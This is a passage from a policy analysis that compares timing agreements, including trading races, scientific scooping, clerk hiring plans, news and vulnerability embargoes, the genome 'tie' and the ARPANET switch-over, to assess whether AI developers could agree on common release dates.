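For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute in each stock. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about 20 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). Averaged across all trading, races cost about 0.5 basis points, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. The researchers estimated the total for the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

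They also estimate that a market design that ended these races would make trading 17 percent cheaper, measured by the cost of liquidity. They project this figure from races under the existing rules. A comparison of exchanges before and after they began trading in batches would be stronger evidence, because traders might find new ways to compete once speed was no longer profitable.

Six firms account for over 80 percent of all race wins and losses. In the repeated-game models, such frequent contact between the same few rivals should make restraint easier. The firms race anyway, perhaps because one that held back would leave the prize to the other five. According to the slides on batch auctions, years of investment in speed have not eliminated the prizes.

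An exchange can introduce batches without the traders' agreement because it controls when trades are executed, but it may not want to. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes how high-speed traders invest in early access to price data and place their computers inside the exchange's data centre. An exchange that ended the race would presumably lose some of this business.

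### What scientists lose by coming second

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Sometimes two teams work on the same protein and one "scoops" the other by depositing or publishing first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to identify such races and follow what happened to both teams. Their data cover more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

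The losing teams' work received 21 percent fewer citations and was less likely to appear in a top journal. But in a 2023 version of the study, losing a race made a team only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, and Hill and Stein concluded that the races were not winner-take-all.

According to iSchools, Hill and Stein surveyed 877 structural biologists, who overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the penalty for losing it. The respondents guessed that they had a 27 percent chance of being scooped. Even if that guess were right, their expected loss would be only about 6 percent of a project's citations (0.27 × 21), because being scooped reduces citations by an average of 21 percent.

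Exaggerated fears can make people hurry as much as justified ones. AI developers might also overestimate how much they lose by releasing second. If so, better evidence about that loss could reduce the rush without any agreement on release dates.

### How the race affects quality

A scientist who spends longer on a protein structure can improve it, but a rival may finish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this risk lowers the quality of the most attractive projects. They first estimated each structure's potential, meaning how much attention it was likely to bring. According to Jotwell, the estimate used only information available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and earlier papers on related topics.

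They then compared potential with measures of quality in the archive, including data resolution and how well the finished model fits the data. Structures with higher potential attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

To test whether important proteins are just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. Among these scientists, a protein's potential had a weaker connection with the speed and quality of the work. If difficulty explained everything, their work should have suffered just as much. The comparison isn't a perfect test, because the two groups might also differ in equipment or experience, but it makes competition a much more likely cause.

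Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures added to the archive since it began in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Science would not necessarily have been better off by that amount without races, since other researchers also benefit from getting results sooner.

The findings on scientific priority are the closest field evidence for the claim behind a release tie, that competition to be first makes people release worse work. Scientists rushed even though anyone could inspect the quality measures. AI developers may have even more reason to cut testing, because outsiders often cannot see how much testing they do.

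### Journals that protect the second team

Some journals, including the life-sciences journal *eLife* and those published by PLOS, offer scoop protection. They will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same finding, normally if they receive it within a set period. The journal treats the two papers as roughly simultaneous when making its decision, so scoop protection is a tie window that opens with the first publication.

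Leonid Tiokhin, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, and colleagues modelled its effect. Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science* quotes Tiokhin as saying that it "reduces the temptation to rush the research" and gives scientists time to collect more data, but is "no panacea". This evidence comes from a model of how scientists respond to incentives, so it doesn't show how much the journals' policies have changed real research.

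A journal can decide to ignore who was first, but it cannot make readers cite both papers equally or hiring committees value them equally. In the payoff table for developers A and B, scoop protection would raise the waiting developer's payoff of 4 but preserve much of the early mover's 14.

### Why hiring dates move earlier

Employers who want the same graduates often agree not to make offers before a certain date. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) collects the histories of several dozen markets with timing problems, most of them for newly qualified professionals. In many of these markets, hiring moved earlier from year to year until employers were signing contracts up to two years before the job began.

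In unravelling, an employer that waits until the usual date loses some of its preferred candidates, so it hires a little earlier the next year, and its rivals do the same. The drawback is that with each step, employers have to judge students who have completed less of their training.

Roth shows in *Marketplace Institutions Related to the Timing of Transactions* that hiring unravelled even among large law firms, where pay can adjust. The problem can therefore arise even when employers are free to compete by offering more money. AI developers' freedom to compete on price likewise wouldn't protect a common release date.

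### Four decades of plans for law clerks

US federal judges hire recent law graduates as clerks, and a clerkship with a distinguished judge is among the most prestigious first jobs for a lawyer. In the 1950s, judges chose clerks at the end of the third and last year of law school. By the end of the 1980s, many made offers in February or March of the second year, and some in January.

Judges have repeatedly tried to stop this. The table combines accounts from Roth and Xing; Avery, Jolls and colleagues' *The Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (2001); and Tobias's *Salvaging the 2013 Federal Law Clerk Hiring Season*. It also includes the current plan.

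| Period | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Interviews from September of the third year, with no fixed date for offers | A substantial number of judges ignored it, and the effort ended |
| Later 1980s | Deadlines in April or July in several circuits | Many judges refused to follow them |
| 1990 | No offers before 1 May of the second year | Some judges called early, and no rule replaced it in 1991 |
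| Until 1998 | Another attempt by the Judicial Conference, the courts' policy body | The conference gave up, and hiring moved to the start of the second year |
| 2003 to 2013 | A voluntary national plan | It worked for many trial judges but less well for appeals judges, and then collapsed |
| Since 2018 | A new voluntary plan, with hiring after the second year | Many judges follow it, while others hire first-year students |

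In the 1990 attempt, nine of the 13 federal circuits, the divisions of the appeals courts, adopted some version of the rule, as did most judges in one other circuit. Some promised to follow it only if every other circuit agreed. The judges tried to keep offers open for 24 hours but settled on one hour.

A few judges telephoned students before the deadline of noon on 1 May. Those students then called the judges they preferred, which set off more early deals. At noon, the remaining judges made offers so quickly that hiring in the District of Columbia Circuit was almost over by 12:15.

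In a survey afterwards, 52 of the 65 circuit judges who replied (80 percent) said that at least one applicant they wanted to interview had a clerkship before the deadline. Many judges wanted the same few students, so a small number of early offers could have affected most of them. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of judges or students who broke the rule.

Alex Kozinski, a judge who opposed the plans, argued that a common date favoured the most prestigious judges. They could wait and still get excellent clerks, but a less established judge could attract a gifted student only by offering a job early. A smaller AI developer could object to a release tie for the same reason.

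The next national plan lasted about ten years. When it began to fail, the judges who ran its application website moved the official first date for third-year applicants from 19 August to 28 June 2013, according to Above the Law's *Clerkship Hiring Is Getting Earlier And Earlier* (2013). The District of Columbia Circuit announced that its judges would each hire when they thought appropriate, and NALP's *Judicial Clerkship Info for Career Services* later described the plan as "effectively discontinued".

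#### The current plan

The chief judges of four circuits endorsed a new plan in February 2018. The legal writer David Lat told Bloomberg Law that it would "probably fall apart" because individual judges could gain by defecting.

Despite that prediction, the plan is still in use, with some changes. Judges at first promised to keep offers open for 48 hours, according to *Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan, 3rd and 4th Pilot Years* (2020) from OSCAR, the courts' online application system. By 2022, the period was 24 hours (OSCAR, 2022). For 2026, judges could accept applications from 8 June, contact students from 9 June and interview them from 10 June. The day between contact and interviews was an experiment to make the process less frantic. One participating judge told Lat (2026), in *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch*, that the result was still not humane but "much less inhumane".

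*Unraveling in law clerk recruitment, along political lines* (2026) quotes the Harvard Crimson's finding that most judges still follow the plan when they hire from Harvard Law School, but a growing number hire students months earlier through informal networks. The judges who hire early are disproportionately conservative. In Above the Law's *Conservative Judges Hiring Clerks Before 1L Exams* (2026), one student describes classmates who had clerkships arranged by the autumn of their first year, before taking any exams.

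Judges gave a similar account in *Stacking the Deck* (2026), a study based on interviews with 146 federal judges. One circuit judge, quoted by Xira, said that the few conservative first-year students at Yale would "be gone in January". According to the study's abstract, reproduced by beSpacific, the incentives make restraint "individually irrational" even for judges who dislike the overall result.

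The split may help explain why the plan has survived. Judges who follow it seem to compete mainly with one another, for students who also expect to wait, so they lose little when a conservative judge hires early. AI developers could not separate themselves from outsiders so easily, because if a developer outside a release tie launched early, the members' customers could buy its system.

According to Above the Law, the study also found that the plan and the online system led students to apply to hundreds of judges they had never researched, and made "stacking", in which graduates take several clerkships in a row, more common. A common date can change what people compete over without making the competition less intense.

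### Rules that stopped unravelling

American hospitals had the same problem as judges and eventually solved it. By 1944, medical students were arranging their first hospital jobs two years before they graduated. From 1945, medical schools refused to give hospitals information about students before a set date. Hospitals then had little basis for choosing early, and within a few years hiring moved back to the final year of medical school.

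Hospitals began to compete over how long students had to consider an offer. In 1945, offers had to stay open for ten days. By 1949, even 12 hours seemed too long, and the rules set no minimum. Hospitals and students made hurried agreements, which some of them later broke.

In 1952 hospitals adopted a central match, in which medical students and hospitals rank each other and one procedure uses the lists to assign everyone at once. Although the match was voluntary, it still filled most of the roughly 20,000 first-year positions each year when Roth and Xing wrote.

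The match lasted partly because its results are stable. A result is stable if no hospital and student would both rather have each other than the partners they received. Suppose an unstable scheme sends student X to hospital 2, although X and hospital 1 prefer each other to their assigned partners. If X and hospital 1 can foresee this, they will make a private deal before the match. Under a stable scheme, at least one of them would have no reason to accept.

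In the late 1960s, regions of Britain's health service each designed their own match for junior doctors, which created a natural test. Stable schemes in Edinburgh and Cardiff stopped the unravelling. Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield used unstable schemes and later abandoned them, as Edinburgh had abandoned its first. By the time the unstable schemes ended, hospitals and students had arranged up to 80 percent of positions in advance. They then submitted lists with a single name so that the match would confirm the deal.

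In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth compared a dozen markets and found that hiring happened far in advance where employers could demand an immediate answer and candidates could not later change their minds. Because the markets also differed in other ways, Niederle and Roth ran laboratory experiments, which again linked early hiring to these two conditions.

This suggests another way to discourage early AI releases. If customers could cancel without penalty when a rival released a comparable system, an early release would be worth less, even if developers had not agreed on release dates.

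Even a successful match can push competition earlier. Roth and Xing found that some employers used summer internships to choose their future staff before the match took place. AI developers bound by a common release date could similarly use private previews to compete for customers before that date.

### Who controls the clock and the prize

Timing rules generally held where someone other than the competitors controlled the timing or the outcome. An exchange decides when to process orders, and the American medical match assigns students to jobs. Medical schools controlled neither, but they did control information that hospitals needed. Hiring dates for law clerks kept failing because each judge could hire at any time and the courts had no practical way to punish judges who hired early.

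College football shows that formal authority isn't enough to enforce a common date. After the regular season, selected teams play in lucrative "bowl" games, whose organisers want the best teams. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) set a date before which bowls could not invite teams, so that everyone would know which teams had done best. Roth and Xing note that the NCAA had considerable enforcement power but could not make the date hold, and gave up. The failed British matches had central organisers too. In both cases, participants could make private deals and had good reasons to. A regulator that set a common date for AI releases would face the same difficulty if it could not see early access agreements.

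Not every hiring market unravels. Roth and Xing point out that the market for new economics professors worked without serious timing problems or a central match, and that hiring in mathematics, chemistry and biology seemed to be moving later. Two British medical schools, Cambridge and the London Hospital, controlled unravelling with matches that could produce unstable results. Each match had only about 100 positions, and Roth suggested that the hospitals and schools kept to the rules partly because they dealt with one another every year. It was also hard to use the procedure to confirm a private deal.

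The leading AI developers are also few and deal with one another repeatedly. But an AI developer that broke the rules might gain a large share of a growing market, far more than the one junior doctor a hospital gained by doing the same.

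## Case reports from embargoes

Under an embargo, people who have information agree not to release it until a set time. Science journals use embargoes so that competing news outlets publish a story at the same time, and software companies use them to release security fixes together. The two teams that raced to sequence the human genome went further and agreed to finish in a tie. In each case the parties set a common date, although some of them could gain by moving early.

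### News embargoes

Reporters who accept an embargo receive a paper or announcement early and promise not to publish before a set date and time. According to EurekAlert! (2018), a service that distributes science press releases, this gives them extra time to research the story. Physics Today explains that *Science* and *Nature* also place conditions on the scientists whose papers they publish, with separate sanctions for reporters and scientists.

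The usual punishment for a breach is loss of future access. Under its *Embargo Policy*, PLOS takes anyone who breaks an embargo off its press list for as long as it sees fit. This threat is more believable than the one in the repeated games above, where developers punished an early release by rushing their own. A journal loses little by shutting out one reporter, because other reporters will still cover its papers.

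Two organizations can punish the same breach differently. Reuters broke an embargo on two studies from an American College of Cardiology meeting in New Orleans and said the breach was a mistake. According to Embargo Watch's *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the studies, imposed no sanction. The college barred Reuters reporters from its next annual meeting.

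Once one outlet breaks an embargo, the organisation that set it often lifts it for everyone. According to Oransky's *WHO media sanctions have little effect*, the World Health Organization (WHO) did this after an outlet ran a story about children's medicines too soon. The WHO had recently cut off the *New York Times* for two weeks over an earlier breach, but that had not deterred others. *The Scientist* describes several journals lifting embargoes early after a breach, often without naming the outlet responsible.

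Lifting the embargo after an outlet publishes early keeps that outlet's lead short, because its rivals already have the paper and may have finished their stories. Acceleration clauses in drug settlements work similarly. Among AI developers, such a rule would likewise help only those whose systems were ready.

News outlets may break an embargo when a story is valuable enough. In August 2024, Bloomberg News was the first to report that Russia was freeing the American journalist Evan Gershkovich in a prisoner exchange. Poynter reported that Bloomberg had apparently broken an embargo, and that it published before the prisoners were safely back. Bloomberg disciplined several staff members and reportedly fired one of the story's two reporters, according to Mediaite's *Bloomberg News Reportedly Fires Staffer Who Broke Embargo On Russian Prisoner Swap*.

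An organisation can also punish every outlet at once. Romenesko reported in *Census Bureau halts early release of data after two embargo breaches* that the US Census Bureau temporarily stopped giving any reporters early access to its data after two major breaches within days. This gives outlets a reason to discourage one another from breaking embargoes, but it also hurts those that honoured them.

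All these punishments depend on someone controlling information that the outlets will want again. AI developers build the systems they release, so nobody can punish an early release by withholding the next system. A release tie would need some other continuing benefit that a defector could lose, such as eligibility for government contracts.

### The human genome tie

The race to sequence the human genome is a closer comparison because each side produced its own results. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter founded the company Celera Genomics and announced that it would sequence the genome by 2001.

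The public project responded by concentrating the work in fewer centres and buying faster machines to speed it up, according to TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000). It also brought forward the date for a draft sequence, while Celera's target was still 2001. Sulston (2002), in *The Common Thread*, quotes a newspaper report that the new date could let the public side claim "some measure of victory". This is preemption, because the project moved its date earlier by aiming for an incomplete draft.

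The two sides also disagreed about who should have the data. The public project released its sequences every 24 hours for anyone to use. Celera combined them with its own and sold access to the result. John Sulston, who led the project's main British centre, called this a "con-job". Talks on working together broke down in March 2000, according to the *Nature* editorial *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020).

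#### How the two sides agreed

Both leaders had reasons to settle. President Clinton had told his science adviser to make the two sides work together. Celera's share price had fallen from $189 to about $149 after Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that genomic information should be free. In late April, Francis Collins, who led the public project, called Ari Patrinos, a US Department of Energy official who was friends with both men.

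Patrinos invited Collins and Venter to his house for pizza and beer on 7 May. They met there three more times, the last in the week before the announcement, according to the White House (2000) briefing. In an oral history published by the US genome institute, NHGRI (2019), Patrinos recalled that the idea of a tie may have been his. Advisers on both sides had wanted a clear winner. When Collins said that he needed the agreement of the directors of his sequencing centres, Patrinos replied that asking for it would guarantee failure.

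Keeping the group small made an agreement possible but left others resentful. The Wellcome Trust, which funded the British part of the project, felt the negotiators had not consulted it enough. Some issues, including what Blair would say, remained open until hours before the event.

Collins and Venter announced their results together at the White House on 26 June 2000. They also agreed that:

- the two teams would try to publish their papers at the same time, but separately;
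- they would hold a joint conference afterwards to compare results and methods;
- each side would try not to criticise the other in public.

Venter also said that Celera would open its data to academic scientists when it published. In his speech, Clinton expressed support for biotechnology companies and for patents on genetic discoveries, which the *Nature* editorial describes as repaying Celera for sharing the credit.

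TIME reported that Celera was much further along than the public project, which had read 97 percent of the letters but knew the order of only 53 percent. Travis, in *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*, called the outcome an "amicable tie" in which one side had a clear lead and neither had finished. Celera accepted the tie anyway, which suggests that a developer that is ahead might do the same if waiting brought it political support or ended a damaging public dispute.

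#### Whether the tie slowed the work

The tie does not appear to have slowed either side. *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* notes that both kept sequencing throughout the dispute. Collins said in June that the public project had reached its milestone about when it had promised to. The two sides first met only seven weeks before the announcement, when most of the work was done. The race had already shaped that work, and the agreement settled who would get credit for it.

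The agreement may have helped with the papers that followed. The plan to publish together reduced the credit either team would lose by taking longer over its analysis, much as scoop protection does for a single paper. Collins said the public team wanted papers that would "stand the test of time", and almost eight months passed before publication. But analysing a genome was a huge task, and the teams might have taken as long without the agreement.

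The public project published in *Nature* and Celera in *Science* during the same week of February 2001. The teams exchanged papers, as agreed, shortly before their joint announcement on 12 February. Sulston had expected Celera's sequence to be better, because the company could use all the public data as well as its own, but he judged it no better overall.

This revived an argument about method. The public project had mapped large pieces of DNA before sequencing them, while Celera had broken up the whole genome at once and used computers to order the fragments. The public side doubted that Celera's method could have worked without the public project's data. In a 2013 interview with NHGRI, Patrinos said the dispute had never been settled.

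The rivals also had another genome to compete over. Venter promised the mouse sequence by the end of 2000, and the public project had begun work on a different strain of mouse. The day after the White House event, Walgate asked in *Of mice and men* whether the race was still on. AI developers that tied on one release would likewise go back to competing over the next, unless their agreement covered a series of releases.

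### Security flaws that many companies fix together

When someone finds a security flaw in a product, they often tell its maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a fix, called a patch, before attackers learn of the flaw. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If the same flaw affects many products, the makers try to release their patches on the same day. A company that releases early protects its own customers, but attackers can study its patch to find the flaw and use it against the other companies' customers.

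That gives companies some reason to move first, though probably a weaker one than AI developers have. An early patch may improve a company's reputation, but it rarely wins a large share of the market.

#### The 2008 DNS flaw

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in its design that affected products from many companies. Sixteen researchers met on 31 March and agreed to coordinate a patch, according to eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole*. Coordinators eventually contacted about 150 suppliers, and many of them released patches together on 8 July as planned, 99 days after the meeting.

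Kaminsky then tried to keep the details quiet for another 29 days to give organisations time to install the patches. He planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. According to Edge (2008), they largely ignored the request.

On 21 July, a researcher known as Halvar Flake posted a guess about how the flaw worked. Someone at Matasano, a security firm that knew the details, publicly confirmed the guess, then quickly withdrew the confirmation. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* reports that the US government's computer emergency team then warned that technical details were public.

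Flake had made no promise, so there was nothing to punish, and Matasano faced no formal penalty. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought the leak was inevitable because too many people knew. The suppliers may have kept to the first date because they had patches to finish and customers to protect. Keeping to the second required curious outsiders to stay silent after they had learned from the announcement where to look.

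#### The 2017 Wi-Fi flaw and OpenBSD

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef of the Belgian university KU Leuven found weaknesses in WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* says the weaknesses affected all modern protected networks, so almost every maker of Wi-Fi equipment had something to fix.

Vanhoef told OpenBSD, a security-focused free operating system, on 15 July. The provisional publication date was the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that it was "very discouraging" for volunteers to write a fix and then wait a month to release it. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release its patch without explaining what it was for.

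Vanhoef then realised how widespread the problem was. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, began contacting many more companies in late August, and the date moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before the new date.

Vanhoef later called the compromise a bad decision because others could have found the flaw by studying the patch. *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* quotes him as saying that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the end of an embargo. Fichtner (2017) replied in the same discussion that OpenBSD had kept to the original date, so the supposed compromise had given it little.

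Both sides have a case. OpenBSD had permission and waited until almost exactly the date it was first given, but its patch still put users of other systems at risk. The dispute arose because the coordinators extended the embargo after OpenBSD had agreed to a shorter one. The punishment fitted the breach better than exclusion would have, since OpenBSD would still get a warning but have less time to release a patch early.

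#### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM about serious flaws in their processors, which became known as Meltdown and Spectre. MacRumors (2018) reports that Google gave the companies 90 days, its normal limit. The fixes also involved operating system makers and large cloud companies, and the planned disclosure date moved to 9 January 2018. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, confirms that Project Zero made a rare exception for these flaws.

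Willison (2018), in *14th January 2018*, found it remarkable that the secret lasted about seven months, given how many companies had to know. The main clue came from work on the Linux operating system, which is developed in public. Outsiders noticed an urgent and unusual set of changes, and just after Christmas an AMD developer submitted one with a note that nearly explained the problem. The news site The Register then published a report, and Google disclosed the flaws on 3 January, six days early.

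The early disclosure did the most harm to those who had learned of the flaws last. FreeBSD, another free operating system, had heard about them only in late December. It could not estimate when its patches would be ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. Intel told the US government's emergency team only on 3 January, after the press reports. According to SecurityWeek, a House committee later asked the companies to explain who had proposed the embargo and why, when they had notified the emergency team, and how the embargo had affected critical infrastructure and other technology firms.

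The table compares the three cases. DNS appears twice because its two dates had different outcomes.

| Agreement | Parties | Planned wait | Outcome | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS patches | About 150 suppliers contacted | 99 days from the first meeting | Held | None needed |
| DNS details | Those who knew, plus a public request to everyone else | 29 days | Leaked after 13 days | No formal penalty |
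| Wi-Fi | Most makers of Wi-Fi products | About 6 weeks, extended to 13 | One early patch; the final date held | Later warnings for OpenBSD |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Three chip makers at first, then many others | 90 days, extended to about 7 months | Public 6 days early | Questions from Congress, no penalty |

### AI-found flaws and shorter embargoes

People embargo software flaws on the assumption that nobody else will find them soon. AI systems have made that much less likely. In April 2026, the Linux developer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that separate groups were reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to fix them. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, said in the same discussion that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*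 reported that Linux developers later disclosed 442 flaws in three days, and said that AI tools had probably found them.

If an outsider has a 5 percent chance each week of finding a given flaw, the flaw has an 80 percent chance of staying secret for 30 days and a 52 percent chance of staying secret for 90. If the weekly chance rises to 20 percent, these figures fall to 38 and 6 percent, though a one-week embargo would still survive 80 percent of the time. These rates are illustrative, but they show why the risk of rediscovery is greatest for long embargoes.

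The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed to keep a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag secret until 12 May 2026, but an unrelated third party made it public on 7 May. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* attributes the broken embargo to independent discovery. The groups that package Linux for users had expected five days to prepare, but they had learned of the flaw only four hours before it became public.

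Those groups share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list, and its records suggest that short embargoes still work well. The list received 139 reports between January and October 2026, with an average embargo of 8.6 days (Openwall, 2026). Of the 69 embargoes that began in the first half of the year, only two ended a day or more early, one for Dirty Frag and one for another Linux flaw a week later. The records cannot show whether attackers had privately found any of the other flaws.

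Organisations that report many flaws have begun to shorten their deadlines:

- Project Zero now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and no longer adds 30 days for users to install the patch. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.
- Anthropic will replace its 90-day limit in January 2027 with 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

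A party that sets a disclosure deadline may hesitate to enforce it when doing so would hurt users. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws after its own 90-day deadline passed, and it gave the developers responsible for them another 30 days. Software makers also warned Project Zero that an impossible deadline might lead some of them to stop trying to meet it.

Some security researchers question whether embargoes are still worth the trouble. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that secrecy matters much less when attackers can ask an AI model to look for the same flaw. Even a rumour may be enough to help them find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw after learning only roughly what it concerned. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) defends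 a process based on human trust. The mailing list's records partly support that position, at least for embargoes of about a week.

### How a release tie could fail in the same ways

#### Leaks

The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. If each of 150 companies had an independent 99.5 percent chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them did would be 47 percent. With five companies it would be about 98 percent, so the small number of leading AI developers makes secrecy easier to maintain.

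A leak would also do less direct damage to a release tie than to an embargo on a software flaw. The embargo loses its purpose once the details of the flaw are public, but if news leaks that a developer has finished a system, customers still cannot use it before the agreed date. Such a leak might start a rush, though, if a rival concluded from it that the developer was about to release. A theft of model weights would be closer to the DNS leak, because it could give others the system itself.

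#### Inference from visible preparation

Developers preparing a release have to do things that outsiders can notice, such as briefing large customers or letting them test the system. In the Meltdown case, visible preparation ended the agreement early. In a release tie, it could help rivals detect cheating sooner, which would probably support cooperation, judging by the models and experiments. But rivals could also think a developer was cheating when it was only preparing for the agreed date. They would be less likely to make that mistake if they knew in advance which preparations the agreement allowed.

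#### Early movers with an excuse

OpenBSD could defend its early patch because the date had changed and the finder had given permission. An AI developer could make a similar argument if others extended a common date against its wishes, or it could call an early release a limited preview. Vague exceptions would make it harder to decide whether a developer had defected and should be punished.

Silvanovich describes a simpler approach. Project Zero used to negotiate with companies about whether they had fixed a flaw and whether they qualified for extra time. It has now dropped most exceptions and counts a fixed number of days from the day it reports a flaw. A tie with a fixed expiry date would avoid many of the same arguments. But if a developer's testing found a serious problem late, the expiry date would force a release decision, unless the developer could keep waiting alone.

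#### Independent discovery

A developer outside the agreement might build a comparable system while the members waited, and the members could not punish it for releasing early. Leading developers often reach similar results at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography before they announced them together in December 2026. A short wait gives an outsider less time to catch up, as it does with software flaws. The members could also agree in advance that an outsider's release would end the tie, but that would bring back the rush to release.

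#### Outsiders who never agreed

Some outsiders refuse embargoes on principle. The makers of grsecurity, a set of security improvements for Linux, say that embargoes hide differences in how quickly and how well companies respond, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*. A release tie would hide some of the same differences. Customers would not credit a developer for finishing its safety tests months early unless it could publish the results before the common date.

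Others want to take part but are not invited. Unangst argues that embargoes favour large companies, which can advertise their early warnings to customers and then use their size to demand even earlier ones. Small companies fall further behind, and their users remain exposed for longer. A release tie among a few leading AI developers could cause similar resentment if its members shared test results or plans with one another. But if every developer were admitted, more parties could break the agreed date, including smaller ones with less to lose.

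## Case reports from standards and common switch-over dates

Unlike a news outlet that breaks an embargo, an organisation that adopts a new technical standard early is usually at a disadvantage, because everyone it deals with still uses the old one. Technical communities therefore sometimes set a date for everyone to switch together.

### A date that supports itself

Suppose two organisations, A and B, constantly exchange data and plan to switch to a better standard on an agreed date. The payoffs below are illustrative, and A's is listed first in each pair.

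| | B switches | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A switches** | 10, 10 | 2, 6 |
| **A stays** | 6, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B switches, A gets 10 by switching and 6 by staying. If B stays, A gets only 2 by switching, because its data no longer reaches B properly. Each therefore wants to do what the other does. Neither wants to switch before the date, since it would get only 2 until the other followed. In the first payoff table for AI releases, by contrast, the developer that released early while its rival waited got 14.

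Even with an agreed date, A should switch only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to switch, by the same calculation as for the AI developers. Staying on the old standard is also stable, so a community can remain on it for years even if all its members would prefer the new one.

### The ARPANET, 1 January 1983

The ARPANET was the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. Its computers exchanged data using a set of rules called NCP, which did not work well over the radio and satellite networks the department was also developing. *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) allowed about 14 months for the computers to switch from NCP to TCP/IP, the rules the internet still uses.

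During the change, a host that used only NCP could reach a host that used only TCP/IP through a relay, a third computer that used both. Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. If 200 hosts split evenly, the load would be 100 × 100 = 10,000. Postel expected many hosts to run both protocols for a while, and guessed that the figure would peak at 3,825 in September 1982 and reach zero at the end of the year. The load is heaviest when a change is half finished, which is a good reason to set a common end date.

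The network's managers rehearsed the change by blocking NCP traffic for four hours on 1 October 1982, for a day in November and for two days in December. Hosts without TCP/IP could not use the network during these periods. The managers announced the rehearsals in the official bulletin, which had begun as Haughney's *ARPANET Newsletter* (1980).

Many sites were still not ready. A 23 December notice at Carnegie Mellon University, preserved in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, reported reasonably stable contact with only a handful of other sites and predicted several months of poor service.

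A site that needed more time had to apply for an exemption, explain why and give a schedule for converting. In mid-January, the newsletter listed 44 exempt addresses. Twenty-five of the exemptions were due to end on 1 February, and the latest listed end date was 1 May. One exemption covered the computer of the information centre that distributed the newsletter. The University of Delaware also forwarded mail between converted and unconverted hosts.

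Andrew Malis, who wrote the software that blocked NCP, spent New Year's Day cutting off hosts without exemptions and taking calls from unhappy site managers, according to a message reproduced by Craig (2020) in *Question*. Some managers then obtained exemptions, and Malis reconnected their hosts.

Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg Surveys*, reported how many hosts accepted a remote login over TCP/IP.

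| Survey date | Hosts that accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | 83 of 315 | 26% |
| 28 December 1982 | 95 of 314 | 30% |
| 4 January 1983 | 151 of 315 | 48% |
| 25 January 1983 | 182 of 323 | 56% |

The highest share they thought realistic was 89 percent, because some hosts did not offer such services. The surveys also included computers on other networks, which the ARPANET's managers could not cut off. Only 200 of the 328 addresses surveyed in early February belonged to the ARPANET, according to BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority*. McKenzie (2020), in *Question*, dates the end of the conversion to June 1983.

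The number of hosts accepting logins rose by 12 in the three weeks before the last survey of 1982, and by 56 in the week that included the deadline. Some of the late hosts may have had working software and waited for everyone else, as the payoff table predicts. Others probably moved because the managers were about to block NCP. Blocking NCP reduced the payoff for staying on it from 6 to almost nothing, so a host no longer had to trust that others would switch.

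The managers could do this because they ran the network and it was small. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* says it had about 400 hosts and argues that nobody could force such a change on the modern internet.

### World IPv6 Day and World IPv6 Launch

By 2011 the internet was running out of addresses. IPv6, a newer version of its addressing rules, offered vastly more, but a website that supported both IPv6 and the older IPv4 could lose visitors whose computers tried a faulty IPv6 connection first and then waited before falling back to IPv4.

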